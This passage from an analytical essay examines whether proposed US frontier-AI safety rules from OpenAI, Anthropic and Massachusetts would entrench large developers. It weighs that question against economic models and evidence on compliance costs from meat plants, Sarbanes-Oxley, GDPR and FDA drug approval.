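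This spending is evidence against any simple version of the entrenchment thesis. People connected with a leading developer would have less reason to fund a campaign against strict rules if they expected those rules to protect its position. They may expect the rules to cost the developer more than the protection is worth. They may also want a single, mild federal law that would exclude few competitors.

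### The two proposals of June 2026

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on June 2, 2026. It proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also pay for yearly audits. In exchange, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

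OpenAI promised in its blueprint to avoid "locking today's industry structure into law". Khan (2026) found nothing in the blueprint to guarantee this, in a clause-by-clause commentary also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Audits and evaluations would still impose costs on a startup trying to reach the frontier, and how much they held it back would depend on who paid and on a threshold that OpenAI had not defined. Khan saw the design of the tests as a more lasting source of influence. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measurements with the leading developers, and the people who decide how to measure a danger largely decide what counts as dangerous. A challenger would then have to pass tests that its competitors had helped to design.

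Anthropic published its own framework eight days later. Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The framework's clauses only partly support that charge.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework that would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and have either $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending, so most startups would be exempt. Lawfare noted that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt smaller companies that are not at the frontier. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest firms could pay the most. The framework suggested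 that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, which would prevent Anthropic from choosing a friendly one.

Two other clauses fit the entrenchment thesis better. The spending test would cover a well-funded challenger with no revenue, the sort of company that might catch up with Anthropic. The test also has a safety rationale, since a model can be dangerous before anyone buys it. The framework would also create channels for large developers to report distillation to the government and to one another. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it is one of the cheaper ways to catch up. It can spread dangerous abilities, but it also takes customers from the company that paid to develop the original model.

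| Proposal | Who evaluates models | Who could stop a model | State laws on the same risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, with private assessors | Nobody; CAISI only recommends | Overridden |
| Anthropic, June | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | An agency, either directly or through a court | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework |
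| Anthropic, draft leaked in October | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overridden on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. The bill was much weaker than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggested. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that a developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. To suspend the model, the department would then have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend it.

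As Hashim described the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. Hashim still thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

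The June framework had listed enforcement through the courts as one of several ways to prevent government overreach. It had also suggested licensing evaluators and letting an agency update the rules. The draft adopted court enforcement, which protected developers from the government, but left out some of the options that would have made the evaluations stricter.

Hashim thought Anthropic was protecting itself because the Trump administration had targeted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, also thought the draft appeared to put business interests first, though he took the risk of government abuse seriously. A company trying to exclude challengers would probably have written a different draft. Evaluators that certify themselves would compete on price, as Bullock pointed out, and cheap evaluations are a poor barrier to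 entry.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only translated some of the company's ideas into legislative language. In the response Mowshowitz quotes, he promised to narrow the clause on state laws and agreed that the standard for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. In December, Amodei said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), and that his team had gone beyond what he intended. 凤凰网 reported that he took responsibility for two mistakes: presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and overriding too much state law.

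Some readers of his account asked why the head of a private company was designing laws for his own industry, and accused him of wanting to suppress open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. So within two months Anthropic faced critics who thought its bill was too weak to control AI companies and others who thought the company wanted to control who could build AI. Yandle's alliance had partly broken down, because the safety advocates who might have lent the bill moral support were the first to attack it.

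### The split in Massachusetts

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, under the section, independent reviewers would assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least once every 120 days and publish their findings. The state could not use the findings to halt development. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, mainly of whether a developer follows its own safety rules.

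Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI preferred the Illinois law and warned that frequent reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. Google also disagreed with Anthropic on the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

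Salop and Scheffman's account predicts a divided industry. Anthropic's safety policy already committed it to publishing regular risk reports, so the new reviews might cost it less than they would cost a competitor starting from nothing. But the competitors who objected were Google and OpenAI, which can easily afford reviewers. If Anthropic gains an advantage from the law, it is more likely to be over other large companies than over startups. That would not reduce the number of frontier developers unless one of those companies gave up.

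The provision may never become law. The House version of the economic development bill, which passed 148 to 2, contains no rules on frontier AI, and a committee from both chambers has been negotiating since July 30. The bill expires if the chambers have not agreed by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

### What a company's support proves

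A developer might support a rule because it fears the risk, wants one national standard, prefers a mild law to a harsh one, or expects competitors to suffer more. These motives can coexist, and public statements rarely show which ones a developer has. Its positions on specific clauses are more informative, especially when it has to choose between two things it says it wants.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that building on existing state laws would make a national regime easier to establish. The November revision of the FRONTIER Act, which leaves stronger state laws in place, provides a fairly easy test of OpenAI's wish for a single standard. If OpenAI supported this version as firmly as one that overrode those laws, uniformity could not be its main reason. If it withdrew its support, the more likely explanation would be a desire for uniformity or a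 dislike of the stricter state rules.

The evidence about Anthropic's motives is mixed. Its long campaign for state laws is consistent with real fear of the risk, since most competitors opposed those laws and Anthropic could have stayed silent. The October draft is consistent with a preference for mild rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that Amodei was again asking for federal rules on all frontier companies in December and that the idea got a cool reception outside Anthropic. Anthropic would give stronger evidence of fear if it supported a rule that clearly hurt it more than its competitors, such as a power to stop the most capable model at a time when that model is Anthropic's.

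If a developer wanted to exclude challengers, the clearest sign would be a request for low thresholds or for fixed fees on every developer regardless of size. Another sign would be a request to exempt models already on the market, as in the tobacco law. The thresholds Anthropic proposed are high, and OpenAI also said that its requirements should apply narrowly. It is therefore unlikely that either company mainly wants to burden small startups, though either may still want to slow the few well-funded challengers that would cross the threshold.

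Economists have also tried to use share prices to infer who benefits from regulation. If a rule mainly hurts a company's competitors, the company's shares should rise and theirs should fall as the rule becomes more likely to pass. If the rule hurts the whole industry, all of the shares should fall. Michael Maloney and Robert McCormick used this approach in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (1982) and found that textile companies' shares rose when the government limited cotton dust in factories. In 1986, John Hughes, Wesley Magat and William Ricks looked at more of the rule's history and did not confirm the gain. The method would be even harder to apply to AI. Google's parent company earns most of its money from advertising, so a modest change in the prospects of its AI models could easily be lost among ordinary movements in its share price. Investors also hear about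 most bills long before a vote, so prices may already reflect them by then.

Knowing exactly why a company supports or opposes a rule would not be enough to tell how the rule affects the market. Anthropic could support evaluations entirely out of fear of AI's dangers and still gain if the evaluations stopped a competitor. A company can also gain from a rule it opposes. Reynolds fought the 2009 tobacco law, but the law's review of new products protected Reynolds's existing brands just as it protected Marlboro.

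## How fixed compliance costs affect large and small firms

Whatever a company wants from a rule, what the rule costs per unit sold depends heavily on the company's size. Suppose a firm makes q units a year, pays a fixed amount F however much it makes, and spends a further c on each unit. Its average cost is

F/q + c

If a yearly audit adds $1 million to fixed costs, a firm that sells 10 million units must earn another 10 cents per unit to cover it, while a firm that sells 100,000 units must earn another $10. The smaller firm's disadvantage shrinks quickly as it grows. The audit costs it $1 per unit at 1 million units and 20 cents at 5 million. A fixed cost therefore weighs most on very small firms and barely disadvantages a challenger half the leader's size.

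This assumes that both firms pay the same compliance cost, F. In practice, the cost often grows somewhat with firm size, because a larger company has more sites and more complicated operations, or because inspectors expect more of it.

### How many firms a market can hold

Average cost shows which firms are at a disadvantage. To estimate how many will leave the market, economists often use the Cournot model, in which firms sell the same product and each chooses its output while taking the others' output as given. Suppose the price P falls linearly as total output Q rises, so that P = a − bQ, and n identical firms each have a unit cost c and a fixed cost F.

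One more unit earns a firm P − c but lowers the price of everything it sells by b per unit. The firm therefore expands until P − c = bq. With n identical firms, each produces (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and its profit is

(a − c)² / (b(n + 1)²) − F

If anyone can enter, new firms arrive until this profit reaches zero. Solving for the number of firms gives

n + 1 = (a − c) / √(bF)

The number of firms plus one is therefore proportional to 1/√F, where F is the whole fixed cost of being in the business, including factories and research. Doubling F reduces the number of firms plus one by about 29 percent, while a 5 percent rise in F reduces it by about 2.4 percent. An audit that sounds expensive may add only a few percent to F.

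Real markets contain whole firms, which makes the effect uneven. The table assumes that (a − c)²/b is $3,600 million.

| Fixed cost per firm | n + 1 from the formula | Whole firms that can break even | Profit of each after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 6.71 | 5 | $20 million |
| $84 million | 6.55 | 5 | $16 million |
| $100 million | 6.00 | 5 | $0 |
| $105 million | 5.86 | 4 | $39 million |
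| $200 million | 4.24 | 3 | $25 million |

This market supports five firms when each firm's fixed costs are between about $73.5 million and $100 million. A 5 percent rise in those costs drives out a firm only if they were above about $95 million before the rise. If they were $80 million, the rise only reduces profits. If they were $100 million, one firm leaves and the remaining four earn $39 million each, up from zero. When there are few firms, a modest compliance cost will usually leave their number unchanged and occasionally remove a whole competitor.

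In this model, a fixed cost does not change any firm's most profitable output, so it can raise the price only by making a firm leave or keeping a newcomer out. Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs depends on a higher price, so it applies here only if one of those happens.

The model's firms are identical, so it cannot show which of them leave. It also treats demand as fixed, but demand may grow. If the number of customers doubles, b halves, and the market can support as many firms as before even if F has doubled. A safety rule may itself raise demand by making customers trust the product. The model also leaves out money already spent. A company that has built its factory will stay open as long as its yearly earnings cover its yearly costs, including compliance, but a newcomer must also expect to recover the price of a factory. A new compliance cost may therefore deter entry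 for some time before it causes many closures.

### Meat plants after Jack in the Box

In 1992 and 1993, contaminated hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box caused an outbreak of *E. coli* O157:H7 that killed four children in Washington and other northwestern states. The US Department of Agriculture responded in July 1996 with a new rule for meat and poultry plants, under powers it already had. Each plant had to write sanitation procedures and a hazard plan, which required it to identify where contamination could occur, monitor those points and keep records. Slaughter plants also had to test carcasses for bacteria. The hazard plans became compulsory in January 1998 for plants with more than 500 employees, a year later for most others, and in January 2000 for very small plants. A plant counted as very small if it had fewer than 10 employees or less than $2.5 million in sales.

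Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, counted the federally inspected plants that slaughtered red meat in 1993, 1996 and early 2000. The share of very small plants that left the industry rose from 12.5 percent between the first two counts to 19.9 percent between the last two. Entry also rose, from 7.8 to 13.0 percent, and Muth and colleagues thought the strong economy was the most likely reason.

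These percentages cover periods of different lengths, three years before the rule and nearly four years during its introduction. Dividing them by three and four respectively gives approximate yearly rates, which are slightly too low for the later period.

| Plant size | Yearly exit, 1993–96 (%) | Yearly exit, 1996–2000 (%) | Yearly entry, 1993–96 (%) | Yearly entry, 1996–2000 (%) | Plants in 1993, 1996, 2000 |
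|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 4.2 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 639, 609, 567 |
| Small | 5.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 274, 247, 221 |
| Large | 1.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 59, 64, 63 |
| All | 4.4 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 972, 920, 851 |

Most of the apparent rise in exits disappears. Across the industry, yearly exit and entry barely changed. Very small plants closed faster, but new ones also opened faster, and the total number of very small plants fell by about 10 or 11 a year in both periods. It might have fallen faster in a weaker economy.

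Muth and colleagues also found that smaller plants were more likely than large ones to close while the rule was being introduced, after allowing for factors such as a plant's age and local competition. This is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because small plants had also closed more often before it, and only one large plant closed after 1996.

Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns (2007), in *Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation*, ran a better test by comparing plants of the same size over time. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to close while the food-safety rule was being introduced than before it, but less likely afterward. One possible explanation is that the rule brought forward closures that would have happened anyway, for example if an owner near retirement chose to close rather than prepare a hazard plan. For poultry plants,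 the rule had little effect on closures during its introduction and perhaps some later.

The formula F/q + c also oversimplifies compliance costs, because F varied with plant size. In 27 interviews, mostly with people who worked in or with the industry, Muth's team learned that the smallest plants often complied by giving an existing employee, frequently the owner, about an hour of extra work a day. Some large plants hired as many as 20 people for quality control or installed steam equipment to kill bacteria on carcasses. Small plants therefore had a smaller F, but they spread it over much less meat. Many of them also stopped making seasonal or ethnic products because each would have needed its own plan, so the rule could reduce their sales as well as raise their costs.

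Ollinger, Moore and Chandran (2004), in *Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments*, estimated from an industry survey that plants spent about $380 million a year on the rule from 1996 to 2000, plus $570 million on long-term investments. That added only about a third of a cent to the average cost of slaughtering a pound of meat, but small plants had much higher costs per pound than the largest ones. Ollinger and colleagues thought the price of specialized products, such as beef cut to order, might rise by 2 or 3 cents a pound. Small plants that competed with the largest ones in selling ordinary cuts could not charge extra and were in more danger.

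The department's inspection service had predicted that the rule would cost less than $50 million a year. It had counted paperwork, planning, testing and some equipment, but left out much of the labor and the improvements that plants needed to meet the standard. Estimates that officials make before a rule takes effect may therefore be far too low.

Some evidence from the same industry goes against the fixed-cost argument. *Managing for Safer Food* (Ollinger and Mueller 2003) found that the sanitation rules in force before 1996 took about the same share of costs in large plants as in small ones. Much of that work was probably cleaning, which increases with the amount of meat, while a written hazard plan is closer to a fixed cost. The paper also found that large slaughter plants with poor sanitation were more likely to close, whereas small ones could improve their chances of survival by skimping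 on sanitation. Lax inspection of small plants may have offset some of their disadvantage.

Most of the concentration in beef packing came before the 1996 rule, so the rule did little visible damage to competition among the largest packers. The four largest companies' share of steer and heifer slaughter rose from about 36 percent in 1980 to about 80 percent in the mid-1990s, then stayed roughly level. In hog slaughter, the four-firm share rose from about 46 percent in 1995 to 56 percent in 2000, but it had been growing since the 1980s. No new large plant opened while the rule was being introduced, compared with seven in the three years before. That could mean that the rule protected the big packers, or just that the industry had enough large plants.

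### Audits after Enron

The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom led Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Under Section 404(a), the managers of a public company must assess its internal controls, the checks that are supposed to prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test those controls. Companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors had to comply from 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) kept postponing the auditor's test for smaller companies until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010.

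Economist Peter Iliev estimated the cost by comparing companies just above the $75 million cutoff with similar companies just below it. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010), he found that compliance roughly doubled audit fees and lowered the market value of small companies. Companies might have kept their public shareholdings down to stay exempt, so he also used their size in 2002, before they knew where the cutoff would be. His comparison is much better evidence of cause and effect than the meat plant figures, but it applies only to companies near the cutoff.

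In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, compared audit fees at public companies of different sizes. Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 per $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. These figures are for total audit fees, and small companies would pay proportionally more for an audit even without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

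A survey cited in GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) allows a rough check of the formula. Internal compliance costs rose with company size, but far more slowly than revenue. Companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million a year, and companies with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. Spending $1 million would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a $1 billion company, while spending $1.8 million would take less than 0.02 percent at a $10 billion company.

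GAO also followed 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. The median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. They rose by $80,000 the year before, since some companies prepared early, and by $47,000 the year after. An older study of the years 2004 to 2007, which GAO reviewed, found that fees rose by more than 50 percent when companies lost their exemption, compared with about 8 percent for companies that were already covered. The first companies to comply may have paid more because auditors were still learning what the law required. In 2007 the auditors' regulator also removed procedures it considered unnecessary.

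These costs can recur, and people in the industry disagree about their trend. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that the time auditors spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. The regulator replied that its standard had not changed since 2007. Audit fees in GAO's sample, however, stayed roughly flat from 2019 to 2023.

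Sarbanes-Oxley shows the cost of a safety check more clearly than its effect on competition. Fox News reported that RAND Corporation researchers found the Act caused more small companies to leave the stock market, but a company that goes private can still sell the same products to the same customers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) describes a study of small companies that raised outside money. Compared with a control group, companies below the equity value that triggers stricter regulation became 19.1 percent less likely to issue common stock and more likely, by a corresponding amount, to borrow. A young company without steady income may struggle to borrow, so an incentive to avoid selling shares could slow the growth of some companies that would otherwise have challenged larger ones.

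### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, was not a response to any single disaster, so its effects on large and small firms can be studied without the economic disruption that can follow a crisis. Enforcement began on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The law made it riskier for websites to share visitors' data with outside technology vendors that place advertisements, count visitors or host videos.

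Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used during 2018. They connected as if from France, because sites can treat European visitors differently. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors. Sites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook gained the most in relative terms.

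This happened mainly through customers' choices rather than vendors' average costs. In the economists' model, a website weighs what each vendor adds to its revenue against the price of the service and the chance of a fine. When a fine becomes more likely, the website will pay less for outside services. Vendors with high costs can no longer sell at a profit, and the cheapest vendors gain market share. Websites may also think a large vendor is more likely to obey the law. A business choosing an AI supplier after a major incident could reason the same way, even if the law treated every supplier equally.

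By the end of 2018, websites were again using as many vendors as before. According to the later journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the overall rise in concentration had also disappeared, but the rise persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

Weak enforcement probably explains part of the recovery. Regulators fined no website vendors in 2018, and 21 of 30 national authorities later said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Johnson and colleagues found that cuts lasted longer where people considered the national regulator strict. Vendors' services were also improving, so websites would have had reasons to add more vendors anyway. If weak enforcement was the main cause, a rule that officials enforced every year could keep a market concentrated for longer than the GDPR did. The figures count connections between websites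 and vendors, not how much each vendor earned.

### Comparisons across industries

Single cases might be unusual, so *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) compares the growth of federal rules with growth in the number of firms across many US industries from 1998 to 2015. It uses a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in the rules and estimates, using machine learning, which industries each rule affects. A 10 percent increase in an industry's rules was associated with about 0.5 percent fewer firms, both among small firms and among those with at least 500 employees.

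The same increase in rules was associated with a statistically significant 0.6 percent fall in employment at small firms. The estimated fall at large firms was almost the same, at 0.54 percent, but it was less precise and not statistically significant. These estimates therefore do not establish that large firms were less affected. An earlier draft, *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2018), found no significant change in the number of large firms. That result, the most favorable to the entrenchment thesis, did not hold in the revised version.

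The difference between small and large firms was clearer when rules accumulated. Chambers and colleagues found that after two years of above-average growth in its rules, an industry had about 1.4 percent fewer small firms than expected, but they found no clear change in the number of large ones. Faster growth in rules was also associated with fewer new establishments among small firms, but not among large ones. A series of rules after repeated incidents might therefore favor large firms more than any single rule would.

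Other economists using the same kind of data have reached conflicting results. In *Regulating Away Competition* (2017), Bailey and Thomas found fewer new firms and slower job growth in more heavily regulated industries. Goldschlag and Tabarrok found no connection between federal rules and the rate at which new establishments opened. Chambers and McLaughlin traced the disagreement to different ways of measuring entrepreneurship. All of these studies have difficulty separating the effects of rules from the effects of whatever led officials to write them, and counting the word "must" gives a labeling requirement about the same weight as a ban.

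In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi and Zhang estimated the share of each firm's payroll that went to tasks required by regulations. The share was about 47 percent higher for firms with around 500 employees than for the smallest firms. It was also 18 percent higher for medium-sized firms than for large ones, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. Fixed costs alone would make the share highest at the smallest firms. Trebbi and Zhang suggested that exemptions and lighter enforcement protect the smallest firms, while the largest can spread fixed costs over more output.

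The largest firms have a modest advantage over medium-sized ones in absolute terms. In an earlier version of the research, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) estimated that the average firm spent between 1.34 and 3.33 percent of its wage bill on compliance. If a large firm spent 2 percent, an 18 percent difference would put a medium-sized competitor at about 2.4 percent. A gap that small would seldom decide which company survived, though it could matter to one that was barely breaking even.

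### Whether losing small firms helps the largest

On this evidence, a rule that adds a modest fixed cost is likely to reduce the number of firms by a few percent at most. The losses should be greatest among small firms while the rule is being introduced, perhaps over one to three years, but they can last longer if enforcement stays strict or more rules follow. Research on ordinary compliance costs cannot show what happens when a rule doubles the cost of being in business, but the free-entry formula suggests the effect would be much larger.

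When small firms close, the leader's market share usually rises only slightly. Suppose four firms have 40, 30, 15 and 10 percent of sales and a hundred tiny firms share the remaining 5 percent. If half of the tiny firms close and the remaining firms' sales stay in the same proportion to one another, the leader's share rises from 40 to 41 percent and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from about 2,825 to 2,970. If only the firm with 10 percent closes, the leader's share rises to 44.4 percent and the index to about 3,365. That single closure increases the leader's share by more than four times as much as the fifty smaller ones.

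Losing tiny firms might still matter later, because a few might have grown into serious competitors. The studies here can hardly measure that loss, since nobody can observe how a firm that closed or never opened would have done. Most very small slaughter plants were never going to threaten the national meatpackers, but in a young industry the next leader may still be small when the rule takes effect.

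The largest firms have more to gain if the rule stops a medium-sized challenger than if it stops a tiny one. The medium-sized firm is often too big for an exemption but too small to spread the cost over as much output as the leader does. But its cost disadvantage per unit is much smaller than a tiny firm's, so an ordinary compliance cost will stop it only if it was already close to giving up.

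## How approval before release affects small and new firms

When a firm needs approval before release, it faces delay and the risk of refusal as well as the cost of complying. Officials also have some freedom to decide how much evidence is enough, so an applicant may not know what to prepare. All of this is harder on a firm that has no revenue from other products.

Suppose a newcomer spends $500 million developing a product that will earn $250 million a year for four years, and its investors expect a return of 20 percent a year. At that rate the earnings are worth $647 million today, so entering the market is worth $147 million. If approval takes a year, all the earnings arrive a year later and are worth 647/1.2, or $539 million, which leaves $39 million. If there is also a 15 percent chance of refusal, the expected value in millions of dollars is

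0.85 × 539 − 500 = −42

The newcomer stays out of the market even though the regulator charges it no fee. An incumbent with the same product might still go ahead, because it can fund the project from profits or borrow more cheaply.

| Value of going ahead ($ million) | Newcomer, 20% return | Incumbent, 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 147 | 292 |
| One-year wait | 39 | 220 |
| One-year wait and 15% chance of refusal | −42 | 112 |

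A 15 percent chance of refusal is realistic for some products. The FDA approves 80 to 90 percent of the medical devices that companies submit, according to *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023). The example also assumes that the product sells for four years whenever it comes out. If competitors were going to make it obsolete on a fixed date, the newcomer would lose its first year of sales rather than postpone them, and the delay alone would turn a gain of $147 million into a loss of $61 million.

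Requiring a license to train an AI model is in one respect less risky for a newcomer than requiring one to release it, because a refusal comes before the company has paid for training. But a regulator deciding before training can't test the model, so it would have to rely more on its opinion of the company, and it may not have an opinion of a company it has never dealt with.

### The 1962 drug law

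The best-studied approval rule is the American drug law that Congress passed after the thalidomide scandal. The previous law, from 1938, covered only safety and gave the FDA 60 days to object to a new drug. Reviews averaged about seven months, though, because the FDA could ask for more information and restart the 60 days. By the end of the 1950s companies were introducing more than 50 new drugs a year.

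Besides ending automatic approval and requiring proof that a drug worked, the 1962 law required companies to submit animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people, and to get FDA approval for claims in advertisements. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, cites an estimate that developing a new drug cost $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972. About one in three drugs that entered human trials in the 1950s reached the market, but fewer than one in ten did afterward.

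In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), Grabowski and Vernon compared the five years before the law with the two five-year periods after it. They measured innovation by the sales of new drugs in their first three full years. The last row of the table comes from their work with Thomas.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
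| Share of innovation, four most innovative firms (%) | 46.2 | 54.6 | 61.0 |
| Share of innovation, four firms with the largest sales (%) | 24.0 | 25.0 | 48.7 |
| Share of all drug sales, same four firms (%) | 26.5 | 24.0 | 26.1 |
| New drugs' share of all drug sales (%) | 20.0 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

Part of the fall in the number of firms would have happened just because there were fewer drugs, about a third as many in the last period as in the first. If chance alone had decided which third remained, a firm with one drug would have had a 67 percent chance of ending up with none, compared with 2 percent for a firm with ten. The number of firms left would therefore depend on how the drugs were divided among them at the start. If all 51 firms had about the same number, around 43 would still have introduced at least one. If about half had only one or two and a few had many, around 32 would have. The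 actual number was 23. On these assumptions, the smaller number of drugs explains roughly 30 to 70 percent of the fall.

The rise in the top four's share from 46.2 to 61.0 percent is also hard to interpret, because Grabowski and Vernon picked the most innovative firms separately for each period. When there are few drugs, one or two best-sellers are enough to put a firm in the top four with a large share. The four firms with the largest total sales are a better test, because having fewer drugs gives no particular reason for their share of innovation to rise. Their share still doubled, from 24.0 to 48.7 percent. In dollars, their innovation grew from about $293 million to $354 million, though some of that growth may be inflation, while other firms' innovation fell from about $927 million to $373 million.

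That shift came after 1962–66, when the number of new drugs had already fallen by more than half but the largest four firms still had only 25 percent of innovation. Drugs take years to develop, so a delayed effect is plausible, though a few successful products at large companies could have produced the same figures.

New drugs fell from 20 percent of sales to 5.5 percent, so companies with established products faced much less new competition and their position became more secure. Market shares alone would not have shown this effect of the law, because the largest firms' share of all drug sales hardly changed.

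### Was it the law?

The economist Sam Peltzman used figures from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the 1962 law, and attributed the entire shortfall to the law. Grabowski and colleagues objected that this included the effects of everything else that had changed. The FDA thought that scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had also made doctors and drug companies more cautious, and better laboratory methods had made safety testing more expensive, which might have happened even without the law. In the expert ratings Peltzman collected, fewer than 10 percent of new drugs were rated ineffective both before and after 1962, which counts against the suggestion that the law had only kept out useless drugs.

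Comparing the United States with Britain helps separate these explanations. British scientists faced the same shortage of easy discoveries, and thalidomide had frightened British doctors and companies too, but Britain's rules were much less strict. The cost of producing a new drug rose in both countries, but more in the United States. Grabowski and Vernon report that the stricter regulation by itself roughly doubled the American cost. That increase is far larger than the ordinary compliance costs of meat plants or public companies, and large enough to change how many firms a market can support.

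Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, used the same British comparison to study firms of different sizes. The smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest had modest declines, and apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales. This is some of the strongest evidence for the entrenchment thesis in any industry, because the British comparison separates the law's effect from worldwide trends and the largest firms appear to have benefited.

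Britain is an imperfect control because many of the same multinationals worked in both countries and increasingly moved activity from one to the other. Of 57 American discoveries that went on sale in Britain in 1960–62, 38 had gone on sale in the United States first. In 1972–74, only 8 of 28 had, and 12 had not reached the American market. A company with foreign operations could earn money and learn about a drug abroad while it waited for the FDA. A small domestic firm could license its drug to a foreign company, but finding a partner and agreeing on terms was costly.

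### Why larger firms get faster approvals

Delay is a bigger barrier if small firms wait longer than large ones. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 drugs that companies submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. Within 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 percent of the applications from companies in the highest sales category, but only 15 percent of those from the smallest. About one in four of the small companies' drugs never received approval. Most earlier studies covered only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, which made the advantage of size look less than half as large.

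Carpenter and colleagues found little sign that regulatory capture was the explanation. Foreign companies, which can't contribute to American election campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than domestic ones. Older companies waited longer than younger ones. Lobbying sometimes appeared to speed up approval, but in simple comparisons the effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many drugs a company had submitted before.

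Experience with the FDA explained much more. A company with 30 submissions could expect approval 15 to 18 months sooner than a company with one. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's caution. A recall won't repair officials' reputation after they approve a dangerous drug, so they wait until they know enough, which takes less time when they already know how a company tests and manufactures its products. Familiarity can help even a company whose safety record is slightly worse than average, because officials know what to expect from it.

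Patient groups and newspapers also pressed the FDA to approve drugs for diseases that had no good treatment, and the pressure eased once a drug was available. The first companies to treat a disease therefore tended to get faster decisions than those that followed. The tenth drug for a disease waited about two months longer than the first, although this difference disappeared in comparisons within broad medical categories.

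Familiarity and these pressures together accounted for as much as 70 percent of the large firms' advantage, and familiarity alone for 30 to 55 percent. The study could still have missed some capture. It covers only drugs that reached the FDA, so it can't show whether large companies influenced the earlier rules on clinical trials in ways that made small ones give up. It also used lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 to represent the whole period.

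Protecting a regulator from lobbyists would not remove an advantage that comes from familiarity, but clearer instructions might reduce it. Rogers cites medical device research that found newer firms' approval times fell by about 40 percent when the FDA published guidance on what it expected.

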